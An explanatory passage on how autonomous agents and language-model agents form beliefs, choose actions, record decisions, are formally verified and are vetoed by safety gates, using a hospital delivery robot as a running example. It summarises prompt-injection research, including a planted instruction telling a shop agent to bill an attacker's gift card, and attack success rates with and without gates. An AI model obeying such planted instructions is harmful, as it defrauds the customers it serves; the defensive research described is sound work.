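At 0.32, the floor is about twice as likely to be dry as wet, but the detour is still the better choice. The robot took the detour because it estimated about a one-in-three chance of a spill, and driving through a spill is ten times as bad as taking the detour. "It took the detour because it believed the floor was wet" would be a false explanation of this decision.

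The calculation also shows which errors would change the robot's action. The robot takes the detour whenever the probability is above 0.10. If it wrongly counted two reports through one smeared lens as independent, it would arrive at 0.81 instead of 0.32 but still take the detour. If it had missed the only report, the probability would have stayed at 0.05 and the robot would have driven on.

The threshold probability for taking the detour is the time the detour takes divided by the time lost to a spill. It would be 0.02 for a two-minute detour and 0.40 for a forty-minute one. Because the threshold varies, any program that uses one fixed cut-off to turn probabilities into plain statements can choose the wrong action. If the robot accepted "the corridor is wet" only above 0.9 and otherwise treated the floor as dry, it would drive on after two independent reports and lose an expected 81 minutes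 instead of 10.

Someone has to put a number on how bad each outcome is, and these numbers can be harder to defend than the probabilities. Minutes are a reasonable measure of the harm from a late delivery but a poor measure of the harm to an injured patient. This is one reason to add a separate layer that vetoes dangerous actions regardless of how they score.

### Fixed plans, calculation and look-ahead

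Fixed plans are quick to use and don't require estimates of how likely or how bad each outcome is. People can also check them before the system runs. Izzo and colleagues give the example of a boat that searches the sea for mines. One of its plans applies when the boat has finished a block of sea, believes it missed some spots, and does not believe the sea is too rough. The boat then stops, works out a new route and goes back. A naval officer who has never written a program could read this plan and point out problems with it.

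But the boat can also carry on and return to the missed spots at the end of the mission, and its beliefs may permit either course. Izzo and colleagues propose that the program choose by looking ahead. It holds a model of itself and its surroundings, with probabilities for events such as rough weather and for whether its actions succeed. A model checker calculates each applicable plan's chance of success from the current situation, and the program picks the plan most likely to succeed. The context conditions still determine which plans are available, but the program no longer chooses among them arbitrarily.

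The model for the boat had 270,268 possible states. A laptop took 38 seconds to build it and then about two seconds to calculate that the boat would complete its mission within 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.64. That two-second delay is acceptable for a boat but too long for a robot when a patient steps out in front of it. Izzo and colleagues timed the calculation but didn't test whether boats that choose actions this way complete more missions.

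Look-ahead can also show that the robot should gather more evidence before it commits itself. Suppose that, after the first spill report, the delivery robot can get a reading from a second, independent detector. With probability 0.36 that detector reports a spill too, the belief rises to 0.81, and the robot takes the detour for 10 minutes. With probability 0.64 it gives an all-clear, the belief returns to 0.05, and the robot drives on at an expected cost of 5. The average is

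0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 5 ≈ 6.8 minutes,

compared with 10 for taking the detour at once. The second reading is therefore worth having if it takes less than about three minutes. A program that compared only driving on and the detour would miss this.

A simulated future can only be as accurate as the beliefs it starts from. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) describes a self-driving car that is planning to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the other car is fast, it will have passed before the turn, but if it is slow, the two will collide. The self-driving car believes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow, but its sensor swaps the two colours at a distance. It therefore mistakes a slow blue car for a fast red one at first and judges the turn safe. The mistake is harmless only because the car doesn't have to decide yet. One step later,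 it sees the correct colour and revises its judgement.

Rakow's car also follows a different rule from minimizing expected cost. It ranks its goals in a fixed order, with avoiding collisions above making the turn, and it has to succeed whatever the surroundings do. A delivery robot with this rule would take the detour if there were any chance of a spill. The rule suits a car facing a collision, but it could make a delivery robot almost useless, since a spill is nearly always possible.

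Designers can combine stored plans with calculation. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) describes an agent that calculates plans from probabilities and keeps them for reuse. The design assumes that little has changed in the last few steps. If the world changes too fast for this, the agent also needs a lower layer that reacts more quickly. For the delivery robot, a sensible division would be fixed rules for emergencies, stored plans for routine trips, and calculation when several plans fit and some mistakes would be worse than others.

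### Learned components in the cycle

Programmers have long used machine learning to improve individual steps of the BDI cycle. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) includes some older systems in which the agent learns from experience which of its plans tend to succeed in which situations. This changes only the selection function, so people can still read the plans, their conditions, and the list of plans that the agent passed over.

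Language models usually take over more of the cycle. Of the 98 works in the survey, 50 use language models in some way. The most common use of machine learning is planning, which appears in 62 works. In 51 of these, the learned component writes new plans, often as ordinary text. Only three works use learning to filter intentions, and none uses it to generate the options from which the agent chooses. Agiollo and Omicini included many agents whose makers never described them as BDI agents, so the counts depend partly on how the two sorted the works, but the gap between 62 works for planning and none for generating options is too large to result from sorting.

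When a language model goes straight from a description of the situation to a plan, it may or may not have weighed other options internally, but the program has no list of rejected options to help explain its choice to the nurse. Agiollo and Omicini suggest having a learned component propose options and a conventional program check whether they are valid. For example, the delivery robot's language model could propose "use the service lift", and ordinary code could reject it because the robot is too heavy, leaving a record of both the option and the reason for rejecting it.

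### When beliefs and actions come apart

A language model may not act on its beliefs even when they are accurate. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu studied this in three games with hidden information (*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, 2026). In the simplest, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round, and the model has to infer from past rounds how often the opponent plays A. The second is a form of three-player poker with hidden cards. In the third, The Chameleon, players give one-word clues to a secret word, and one player who doesn't know the word tries to go undetected. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B because outsiders can read these models' internal activity.

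The researchers measured each model's beliefs in two ways. They asked the model directly, for instance how likely the opponent was to play A. They also trained a linear probe, a simple program that predicts the same hidden fact from the model's internal activity just before it acts. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they had to use a cruder method. So the models' internal activity contained information that was missing from their answers.

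Sobotka and colleagues use the term observation-belief gap for the difference between the hidden facts and what can be recovered of them from the model. When the model had to infer which of two types of opponent it was facing, the probe was right more than 75% of the time for the larger models if this took one step of inference, but less than 65% if it took two. Guessing would give 50%. The models' belief updates also drifted away from Bayes' rule as a game went on. By round 10 of the simplest game, their correlation with the correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value.

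The belief-action gap is a model's failure to choose the action that is best given its beliefs. In one of the study's prompts, the model earns 3.7 points if both players choose A and 4.2 if both choose B. It earns 9.1 if it plays A against B, and 8.5 if it plays B against A. If *q* is the probability that the opponent plays A, playing A earns 3.7*q* + 9.1(1 − *q*) on average, and playing B earns 8.5*q* + 4.2(1 − *q*). B is the better choice when *q* is above about 0.51. A model that believes *q* is 0.63 should therefore play B, for an average of 6.9 points instead of 5.7. The robot's choice between the corridor and the detour involves the same kind of calculation.

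The models often failed to choose the best action given their beliefs. Best responses to the beliefs that the probe decoded would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama scored 34, and best responses to its decoded beliefs would have scored about 97. Best responses to the beliefs that the models stated in words would also have earned more than their own play.

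The 95% figure concerns the opponent's tendency to play A, which is close to a simple count of past moves. When Sobotka and colleagues trained a similar predictor on the game's history, without a language model, it did nearly as well as the probe. So the result shows that the information was available to the model when it chose, but is weaker evidence that the model had formed a belief in any richer sense.

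Other tests examined whether the decoded beliefs affected the choice. When the researchers altered the internal activity to imitate a different belief about the opponent, play in the simplest game moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Beliefs written into the prompt had a stronger effect on actions but did not reliably improve the score. Irrelevant labels also influenced the choice. Llama favoured the action labelled "A", even after the researchers swapped the labels.

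The three models were asked to choose an action without writing out any reasoning, and they are well behind the best models available in late 2026. Newer models did better. For GPT-5.4 mini, acting on its own stated belief would have raised the score in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, mostly lost the preference for particular letters. Sobotka and colleagues did not report a score comparison for these two models, so it is unclear how much written reasoning narrows the gap between belief and action.

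A model can therefore state a correct belief without having based its choice on it. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot, writes that a spill has a probability of 0.32, and takes the detour. The action fits the belief, but the model might also have taken the detour at 0.05, perhaps because the prompt listed it first. Designers can avoid this doubt by having the language model supply only the probability, while a few lines of ordinary code calculate each action's expected loss and pick the action with the lowest. The stated belief then does help determine the choice, because the code uses only that probability and the losses assigned to the outcomes. This works only where somebody can list the actions and assign losses to their outcomes in advance.

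### What to write down at the moment of choice

The program should write the decision record before the action begins, and copy it from the same stored values that the selection used. For the choice after one report, the record might look like this:

```
Robot 7, 09:14:22

Observations  Front camera: one spill report, 09:14:20
              Door sensor: detour open, 09:12:05
Beliefs       Spill in corridor: 0.32 (prior 0.05, one report, factor 9)
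              Detour open: yes
Costs         Driving through a spill: 100 min; detour: 10 min
Options       Drive on       rejected: expected cost 32 min
              Ask operator   rejected: no operator on duty
              Take detour    chosen: expected cost 10 min
Action        Take detour, started 09:14:23
```

Designers are most likely to leave out the reason for each rejection, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. In a BDI agent, a plan may be rejected because its context condition was false, because it conflicted with an existing intention, or because the selection function chose another plan. These reasons need different repairs, because an engineer should check the underlying belief if the condition was false, but the plan order if the plan was rejected only for coming later in the file.

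The list of options also helps people notice which ones are missing. This record doesn't include a second reading, which might have saved a few minutes. The program evidently never considered one, and correcting its beliefs would not have changed that.

If a language model made the choice, the record should include the model's version and its full input and output. It should also label the model's reasons as statements by the model. A sentence such as "I rejected the corridor because of the spill" is evidence about the decision, whereas the line "expected cost 32 min" in the record above is part of the calculation that produced the decision.

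In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka similarly argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which continuously stores sensor readings and relevant internal data. Investigators could then find out why a robot caused an accident, which they need to know before anyone can hold the right people responsible. A continuous recording also covers events that a decision record misses. If the program discards an event because no plan applies, it makes no choice and writes no decision record, but the black box would still record the event arriving and the robot standing still.

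The engineering association IEEE has since published IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems drafted by a group that Winfield chaired. It distinguishes five groups who need different information: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings. For each group, it defines testable levels of transparency from 0 to 5. At level 3 for users, a person can ask the system for a brief explanation of what it has just done. The delivery robot could answer from its decision record. At level 4, a person can also ask what the system would do in a given situation, such as a spill when the detour is closed. To answer, the robot has to run its selection again with different beliefs, so its makers have to keep the plans, costs and selection rule in a form that it can rerun.

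## Blocking unsafe choices and correcting the beliefs behind them

A decision record helps people after something has gone wrong, but explicit beliefs can also help prevent accidents. Before a hospital deploys a robot, its developers can prove that the program will never choose an action it believes to be dangerous. While the robot runs, a separate program can block individual actions. People can also correct the robot's beliefs, goals and plans.

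### Proving what an agent will never choose

An engineer who wants to prove that a robot is safe might start with this formula:

```
□ ¬bad
```

The box means "at every moment from now on", ¬ means "not", and "bad" stands for whatever the robot must avoid, such as driving through a spill. Together they mean that nothing bad ever happens. Nobody can prove this for a hospital, because the proof would need an accurate model of every floor, sensor and patient. Dennis and colleagues replace it with a formula about the agent:

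```
□ B_agent ¬bad
```

B_agent means "the agent believes that", so at every moment the agent believes that nothing bad is happening. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase this as the agent never believing that something bad happens. (These differ if the agent has no belief either way, which the closed-world assumption rules out.) Similarly, they change the goal ◇good ("something good eventually happens") to ◇B_agent good.

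In practice, they often check that the agent never takes an action without the belief that makes it acceptable. For a car with cruise control, they proved

```
□ (A_car accelerate → B_car safe)
```

which means that whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. The delivery robot needs a similar guarantee that whenever it drives into the corridor, it believes the corridor is dry. Its plan for the corridor already has this as a context condition, but that may not be enough. Suppose the plan has two steps, closing the medicine drawer and then driving. If a spill report arrives while the drawer is closing, the robot may drive anyway, because it checked the condition before the first step. A model checker would find this case, because it tries every change of belief that could follow each action.

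The method has five steps:

1. Write the agent's program and list everything that can reach it from outside.
2. Run a model checker on the program with every combination of those inputs, including combinations that could never occur.
3. Add assumptions about the world, written as logical statements, and derive what follows from them.
4. If the program changes, return to step 1. If only the knowledge of the world changes, return to step 3.
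5. If there are several agents, check each one separately and combine the results by logic.

The rescue robot from earlier, which searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble, is simple enough for readers to follow the whole proof. Dennis and colleagues first proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited each of the nine squares.

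To cover all possible perceptions, they connected the program to an artificial environment. Whenever the robot asked for sensor input, the environment chose at random between reporting a person and reporting nobody. The model checker followed one choice to its end, then went back and followed the other, until it had explored every possible sequence of reports. Some of these sequences make no sense, such as one in which a person appears in two distant squares in quick succession, but including them means the results hold whatever the sensors report.

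But neither result guarantees that the robot finds anyone. To get from "believes it has found" to "finds", Dennis and colleagues needed three assumptions:

- **Correct sensors:** the robot believes it sees a person if, and only if, they are in the same square.
- **Correct movement:** the robot believes it is in a square if, and only if, it is there.
- **A person who stays still:** the person remains in one square of the grid.

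Suppose the robot never believes it sees a person. By the second result, it eventually believes it has been in all nine squares, and because its movement is correct, it has. One of those squares held the person, who has not moved, so the robot's correct sensors must have made it believe it saw them, which contradicts the assumption. The robot must therefore believe at some moment that it sees a person, and since its sensors are correct, the person is there. An automatic theorem prover confirmed this for the nine squares. The proof fails if the person can move, because they could crawl from a square the robot has not searched into one it has.

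A second robot in the example lifts the rubble. Dennis and colleagues proved separately that the searcher sends a message when it finds someone and that the lifter acts on such a message. To combine the two results, they had to assume that messages always arrive. For a lifter that keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear, they could prove only that it will form the intention to free the person, not that it ever does so.

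The guarantee therefore covers the agent's decisions but not their effects, so a formally verified agent can still be unsafe. A delivery robot with a broken spill detector could drive through every spill in the hospital without violating the formula, because it would believe each time that the floor was dry.

Dennis and colleagues reply that any proof about the real world depends on assumptions. If engineers model the robot and its surroundings together, these assumptions end up in the model's code, where users and even the modellers may not notice them. In the rescue proof, they are part of the theorem. A hospital can read "if the sensors are correct", measure how often the spill detector misses a spill, and decide how far to trust the proof. This helps, but no sensor is always correct, so Dennis and colleagues would like to prove statements with probabilities instead, such as how often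 an agent avoids trouble if its sensors are right 98% of the time. The system that Izzo and colleagues built can answer some such questions. For example, it can calculate the highest probability that an agent will ever try to go left and right at once, though the accuracy of the answer depends on the probabilities the engineer supplied.

The method is also slow. Checking a satellite whose thrusters could not fail took 10 seconds, but allowing for faults in three thrusters raised this to 1 hour and 19 minutes. The robot doesn't have to wait for the result, though. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that the checking happens before deployment, on the same code that the agent will run.

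### A layer that predicts and vetoes

While a robot is running, a second program can check what each candidate action would lead to. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues added such a program, which they call an ethical layer, to a small humanoid robot. The layer sits between the part of the controller that proposes tasks, such as walking to an object, and the part that turns a task into movements.

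The layer has four modules. A simulator predicts where each proposed task would leave the robot and any person nearby. A decision module, written as a BDI agent, compares the predictions. If every proposed task would let the person get too close to danger, a planner adds new ones, such as stepping into the person's path, and the simulator tests those too. The fourth module logs the beliefs, predictions, rules and choice. The layer needs the planner because rejecting the robot's bad options would not make it help someone, such as a patient walking towards a spill.

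The decision module compares tasks first by the person's distance from danger, then by how well each task carries out any human order, and last by the robot's own distance from danger. It uses a later criterion only when tasks tie on the earlier ones, and tasks that keep the person far enough away tie on the first. Bremner and colleagues took this order from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which they chose because the laws are simple and well known, not because they make a good ethical code. An earlier version combined everything into one score, which was harder to explain and verify. A fixed order also avoids a weakness of the delivery robot's calculation, which has to express an injury in minutes of delay.

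In the trials, a second robot stood in for the human. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained one object labelled dangerous and one labelled safe.

| Stand-in human | Robot's goal or order | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Stood still | Own goal: the dangerous object | Went to the safe object |
| Stood still | Ordered to the dangerous object | Obeyed |
| Walked towards danger | Own goal: the safe object | Intercepted the human, then went to the safe object |
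| Walked towards danger | Ordered to the dangerous object | Intercepted the human, then obeyed |

In a fifth trial, an extra rule favoured arriving early and waiting for the human. The robot then chose a later interception point, closer to the danger, but met the human head-on instead of from the side. The waiting time made up for errors in its predictions.

These trials show that the mechanism works, but in very easy conditions. Bremner and colleagues report one representative run of each trial. Four cameras tracked both robots, and the stand-in walked at 2 centimetres per second, half the speed of the robot that had to intercept it. A patient walks about fifty times faster than the stand-in. The simulator also modelled people as walking in a straight line to the nearest object ahead, without knowing which objects are dangerous. Both assumptions would be false for a nurse who has seen the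 spill and is about to walk round it.

Bremner and colleagues also used a model checker to test whether the decision module follows its rules. Checking each property took less than a minute when there were two tasks to compare, but with three they gave up after a week. They then assumed that if one task beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third, which cut the time to about three days per property. If that assumption is false, there may be no best task, and the program then selects none. They considered three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but the robot compared five in some of the trials. They checked a model translated from the robot's Python code, not the code itself.

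### Checks on language-model agents

A language model has no readable beliefs for a model checker to examine, so several groups have put readable facts and rules in a separate program, called a gate. The gate doesn't restrict how the model reasons, but it checks each tool call (a request the model makes to outside software) and lets through only the calls it allows.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote such a gate in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In their example, a shop's agent is exchanging an order when it reads a planted instruction to bill the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The gate blocks the agent's call to do this because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the customer's account. The agent then asks the customer, and the gate allows the corrected call.

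The gate takes its facts from the shop's database and a log of earlier events, so the model cannot get past a rule by claiming that the customer agreed. If a fact is missing or garbled, the gate blocks the call, which avoids the danger of the closed-world assumption. Sankar and colleagues proved that for any history of events, the gate allows a call only if the formal meaning of the rules permits it. As with the rescue robot, the proof ensures real safety only if the facts reflect the actual state of the database, every call that matters passes through the gate, and the rules correctly express the written policy.

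They tested the gate with five small language models on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. Without it, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of about 1,400 conversations, compared with none when the gate was on. When the gate only refused a call, the share of completed tasks fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, the share was 70.9%, and the difference from 72.7% could be due to chance. The hints also reduced pointless retries. One model made 271 blocked attempts at 141 different actions without hints, and 144 attempts at 104 actions with them.

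Another test used malicious instructions to try to make the agents do harm. Attacks given directly to the agent succeeded 57.9% of the time without the gate and 5.9% with it. However, the researchers had allowed the agents only to read data, so success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The phone-company tasks are a fairer comparison because they rarely require the agent to change anything. On those tasks, the success rate for legitimate requests stayed at about 75%, while the rate for attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The gate also does not check what the agent writes to people. For example, even if a gate on the delivery robot's motors kept it out of a wet corridor, the robot could still tell a nurse that the corridor is dry.

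Other gates differ in what they do when something fails. *NOMOS* (2026) describes one that returns the exact sentence of the written policy behind a refusal, so that the agent can change its plan and a person can check the rule. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that verifies the agent's plan in advance, checks each tool call, and compares the tool's result with what the tool should have produced. If they don't match, the system aborts the task, because its earlier proofs relied on a false description of the tool. The delivery robot could likewise abort its task if its wheels slipped on a supposedly dry floor.

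The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec, a rule language, prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by code-writing agents and all hazardous actions by agents that control simulated bodies, with a delay of milliseconds per rule. Such results depend on which dangers the rules describe, so *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on such gates, uses "certified" only relative to fixed tests or stated statistical assumptions, not to mean safe in general.

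Rules cannot cover every danger in advance, so some systems predict consequences, as the ethical layer does. In *SafePred* (2026), a language model predicts the risks of each candidate action, and the agent carries out the action only if it passes this check. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with four language models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. On office tasks, vetoes based on predictions raised all four models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for one model and fell for the other three. With the vetoes, the models had to process about six times as much text on office tasks and three times as much on household tasks.

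Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions with irrelevant text for one model. Its safety score on office tasks was 3.5 points higher than with real predictions, and its completion score was 10.5 points lower. When they inverted the predictions, safety rose to 90.1 while completion fell to 13.7. A higher safety score doesn't show the predictions are good, because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. In separate tests, the models often missed risky actions, especially several steps ahead. Designers who add a predictive veto should also test it with scrambled predictions and measure how much work the agent still completes.

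### Correcting beliefs, goals and plans

People can also correct the program's beliefs. In the truth maintenance systems described earlier, withdrawing a belief also withdraws any belief that depended on it alone. The program then has to reconsider its current action, which it may continue for a new reason. Suppose the delivery robot is on the detour because of one spill report, and a technician discovers that a smear on the lens would have set off the detector over any floor. The probability of a spill returns to 0.05, at which the robot would normally take the corridor. But it has already used four of the detour's ten extra minutes. Going back would take four minutes plus an expected delay of five in the corridor, while finishing the detour takes six, so the robot should carry on. If a nurse now asks why it is on the detour, "because of a possible spill" would explain only its original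 decision to turn off.

Removing a belief is different from believing the opposite. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) traces this distinction to a 1985 theory of belief change, which calls such removal "contraction". If a technician deletes "the corridor is wet" because the evidence was bad, the floor may still be wet. But under the closed-world assumption, the program will treat it as dry, so withdrawing a belief is safe only if the program can record the corridor as "unknown".

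Language-model agents often store conclusions as text without recording the facts behind them. In experiments reported in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), researchers corrected a source fact but left an outdated conclusion drawn from it in the agent's memory. Accuracy on later questions fell from 99.6% to 90.7% because the agent kept retrieving the old conclusion. Deleting everything derived from the fact would have discarded mostly correct conclusions, since only about a quarter were wrong after the correction. It is better to mark them all as suspect and check each one.

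*PACMI* (2026) describes a truth maintenance system for such memories. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) adds that the program should record any failed checks, so that the next revision covers those entries as well as whatever depends on the newly changed facts. Otherwise, a conclusion that the first revision failed to repair could stay in memory and look sound.

Changing a goal doesn't change existing beliefs, but it can change many decisions. Suppose a manager worries about the robot sliding into someone and raises the penalty for driving through a spill from 100 minutes to 500. The probability of a spill at which the robot switches to the detour falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Since that probability is 0.05 before any report, the robot will now take the detour on every trip unless it receives an all-clear. The manager may not have intended this, so the program should show which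 routine decisions would change before it accepts the new figure. A new goal can also require new beliefs. For example, a robot that aims not to wake patients needs beliefs about who is asleep.

When somebody removes a plan, the program has to stop any current intention that uses it and find another way to reach the goal, if one exists. Suppose the hospital removes the delivery robot's plan for asking an operator because the calls annoy staff. If the corridor is wet and the detour is blocked, no remaining plan for reaching the ward applies. Under the rules described earlier, the program drops the goal, and the medicines don't arrive.

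Such a change also makes earlier proofs out of date, so the engineers have to check the new program, as step 4 of the method requires. A corrected belief usually needs no new proof, because the model checker has already tried both values of each input. This holds only if the correction reaches the program as one of those inputs. If a technician edits the belief store directly during a plan, the program may enter a state the checker never explored.

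### When the person is wrong

A nurse tells the robot that the corridor is dry, but she is thinking of a different corridor. If the program then sets the probability of a spill to zero, the robot will drive into the spill however many detectors report it. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

The program can instead treat her message as evidence. Suppose staff are right about a floor 95% of the time, whether it is wet or dry. Her message that the floor is dry then divides the odds of a spill by 19. After one spill report, the odds go from 9 to 19 down to 9 to 361, a probability of 0.02, and the robot takes the corridor as she expects. If a second, independent detector then reports a spill, the probability rises to 0.18 and the robot takes the detour. The drawback is that a person's answer no longer settles the question. If both detectors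 had reported a spill before she spoke, the probability after her message would also be 0.18, and the robot would take the detour even if she were standing in the corridor and could see that it was dry.

It therefore helps to distinguish a correction from an order. A nurse who says the floor is dry is giving the program evidence, while one who tells the robot to use the corridor is choosing the action, and the program need not change its belief to obey. Orders can also be mistaken, so the cruise-control program of Dennis and colleagues always brakes when the driver does, but accelerates on the driver's order only if it believes this is safe. For the delivery robot, a mistaken order to wait usually delays it by a few minutes, whereas a mistaken order to drive on could injure someone. But under a rule like this, a car that wrongly believes accelerating is unsafe will refuse a driver who is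 right.

Gates for language-model agents are vulnerable to the same kind of error when they rely on human approval. *Agenra* (2026) describes a gate that checks whether an approval exists and whether the agent has already used it, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly, so a wrong approval passes without invalidating any of the proofs. The record of an approval can also be wrong. Sankar and colleagues used a language model to simulate the screen on which customers confirm an action, and an audit found that the model had produced some incorrect confirmations. Their gate limits the damage by tying each approval to one exact action and accepting it only once, so a customer who mistakenly approves one refund does not also authorize a second.

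Corrections should also be easy to undo. The program can store the nurse's message as a new entry, with her name and the time, and keep the original spill report. When she realizes she meant the other corridor, the program withdraws her message, the probability returns to 0.32, and the robot takes the detour again. If the program passed her message on to other robots, it also has to tell them about the withdrawal.

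## Finding which beliefs led to an action

The delivery robot holds many beliefs that have nothing to do with its choice to take the detour, such as how full its battery is and which lifts are working. A nurse who asks why it took the detour needs only the few beliefs that affected the choice. A program can find these by examining the robot's plans, which determine what the robot must believe before it can take each action. The program can also delete a belief, run the choice again and check whether the action changes. Each method can be used to find some of the other's mistakes.

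### The goal-plan tree

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues describe a method they first published in 2021 for deriving reasons from a BDI agent's plans. They drew on Bertram Malle's research into how people explain their own behaviour. People cite what they believed, what they wanted, and what he calls valuings, meaning what they like or dislike about an action or its outcome. BDI agents already have beliefs and goals, so the researchers added preferences between options.

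The method uses a goal-plan tree, a diagram of an agent's goals, the alternative plans for each goal, and the actions in each plan. In one example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, wants coffee. The kitchen has bad coffee that is free to anyone with a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has good free coffee in her office. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee.

```
Get coffee (one)
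├── Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (seq)
│   ├── Get staff card (one)
│   │   ├── Get own card, if Jo has one
│   │   └── Get colleague's card, if a colleague is available
│   ├── Go to kitchen
│   └── Get coffee there
├── Office coffee, if Ann is in her office (seq)
│   ├── Go to office
│   ├── Get pod
│   └── Get coffee there
└── Shop coffee, if Jo has money (seq)
    ├── Go to shop
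    ├── Pay
    └── Get coffee there
```

The labels in brackets show how the agent works through the branches below a goal. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, distinguishes five types:

| Type | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| all | Carries out every branch, in any order |
| seq | Carries out every branch, in a fixed order |
| one | Picks one of the branches whose conditions hold |
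| sone | Goes through the branches in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds |
| xone | Takes one branch, where no two conditions can hold at once |

The goal type affects what counts as a reason. At a "one" goal, several branches may be open, so the agent's preferences determine which it takes. At a "sone" goal, the order of the branches determines the choice, as in Jason's default plan selection. At an "xone" goal, the condition of the chosen branch already implies that the others failed, so the explanation can leave them out.

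### Collecting the factors

Suppose Jo gets a staff card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. Jo has money, and a colleague could have lent a card, but Ann is out. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own staff card?" The program starts at that action and climbs to the top of the tree, collecting the beliefs, goals and preferences it will cite as reasons, called explanatory factors.

| Where the program looks | What it finds |
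|---|---|
| Goals above the action | Jo wanted kitchen coffee |
| Preconditions of this action and of earlier ones | Jo believed there was a card of Jo's own to get |
| Conditions that held on the branches leading to the action | Jo believed a staff card was available |
| Conditions that failed on other branches | Jo believed Ann was not in her office |
| Other branches that were open | Jo preferred the own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee |

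Of these six factors, the preconditions and the conditions that held explain why Jo was able to get the card, while the failed condition and the two preferences explain why Jo chose to get it.

The program leaves out some true but unhelpful reasons. It skips goals that only offer a choice, such as "get coffee", because the option chosen, "kitchen coffee", is more informative. It also skips any precondition that an earlier step was bound to bring about. If Jo had bought coffee at the shop, the program would not list "I was at the shop" as a reason, because Jo would have walked there to buy it.

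The 2021 version adds two kinds of factor. One covers preparation, as when Jo pays because Jo cannot get coffee from the shop otherwise. The other covers failure. If Jo walks to Ann's office, finds that Ann has left for a meeting and goes to the shop instead, the explanation includes the failed attempt. The delivery robot would need this second factor if it found a bed blocking the detour and turned back. The procedure is fast because its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

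The preferences are the least certain of the six factors because the program has to infer them. When the agent passes over an open branch, the program concludes that it preferred the one it took. This is right if preferences drove the choice, but an agent may instead pick among open branches at random. Winikoff and colleagues label each option with its quality, price and distance, and rank these by importance. The program can then explain that Jo chose the shop because it had the best coffee and quality mattered most. The delivery robot's times in minutes serve the same purpose.

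### Why this action instead of that one

Suppose the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" Getting a colleague's card is the foil, the action Jo did not take. Winikoff produces the answer, a contrastive explanation, by using the foil to filter the full list.

Both actions are ways of getting a staff card. A factor that explains only why Jo wanted a staff card would have led to either action, so it cannot explain the choice between them. The program therefore finds the lowest goal that the two actions share, "get staff card", and drops every factor from above it. This removes the wish for kitchen coffee, the availability of a staff card, Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop. The two remaining factors are that Jo had a card and that Jo preferred using it to borrowing one.

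The filter also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about this action presumably found the earlier ones unsurprising.

How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the two actions diverge at the top of the tree. No factors come from above that point, so under the same rules the answer contains all six.

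People often ask only "Why did you do that?" without stating the foil, the alternative they have in mind. The program then works out the answer for every valid foil and keeps any factor that appears in at least one of those answers. A foil is valid if the agent did not do it and if, at some choice in the tree, one branch could have started with the foil while another started with the actual action. For Jo's card, the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Including the shop brings the answer back to six factors. This method errs on the side of including too much, so a nurse who wants a short answer has to name the alternative she expected.

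Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the full answer for every action with the contrastive answer for each valid foil. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, no more than five levels, and up to five branches per goal, making it roughly similar to a 22-node tree from earlier research. As full answers grew beyond ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed about the same length. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full answers in two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics system.

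Contrastive answers are made by filtering full ones, so they can't be longer. The more useful finding is that their length levels off as the tree grows. A full answer includes factors from every level of the tree, whereas a contrastive answer leaves out everything above the point where the two actions diverge. An agent with hundreds of plans can therefore still give a short answer to a specific question. Winikoff tested with human participants whether people are better off with the short answer.

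A contrastive answer can also miss the real reason. The delivery robot's plans for reaching the ward form a "sone" goal, and it took the detour instead of asking the operator only because the detour comes earlier in the file. If a nurse asks about that choice, the answer under Winikoff's rules is that the corridor was wet and the detour was open. The answer includes no preference because the rules for a "sone" goal treat later branches as if they had never been options. For a true answer, the designer has to add the order as a factor.

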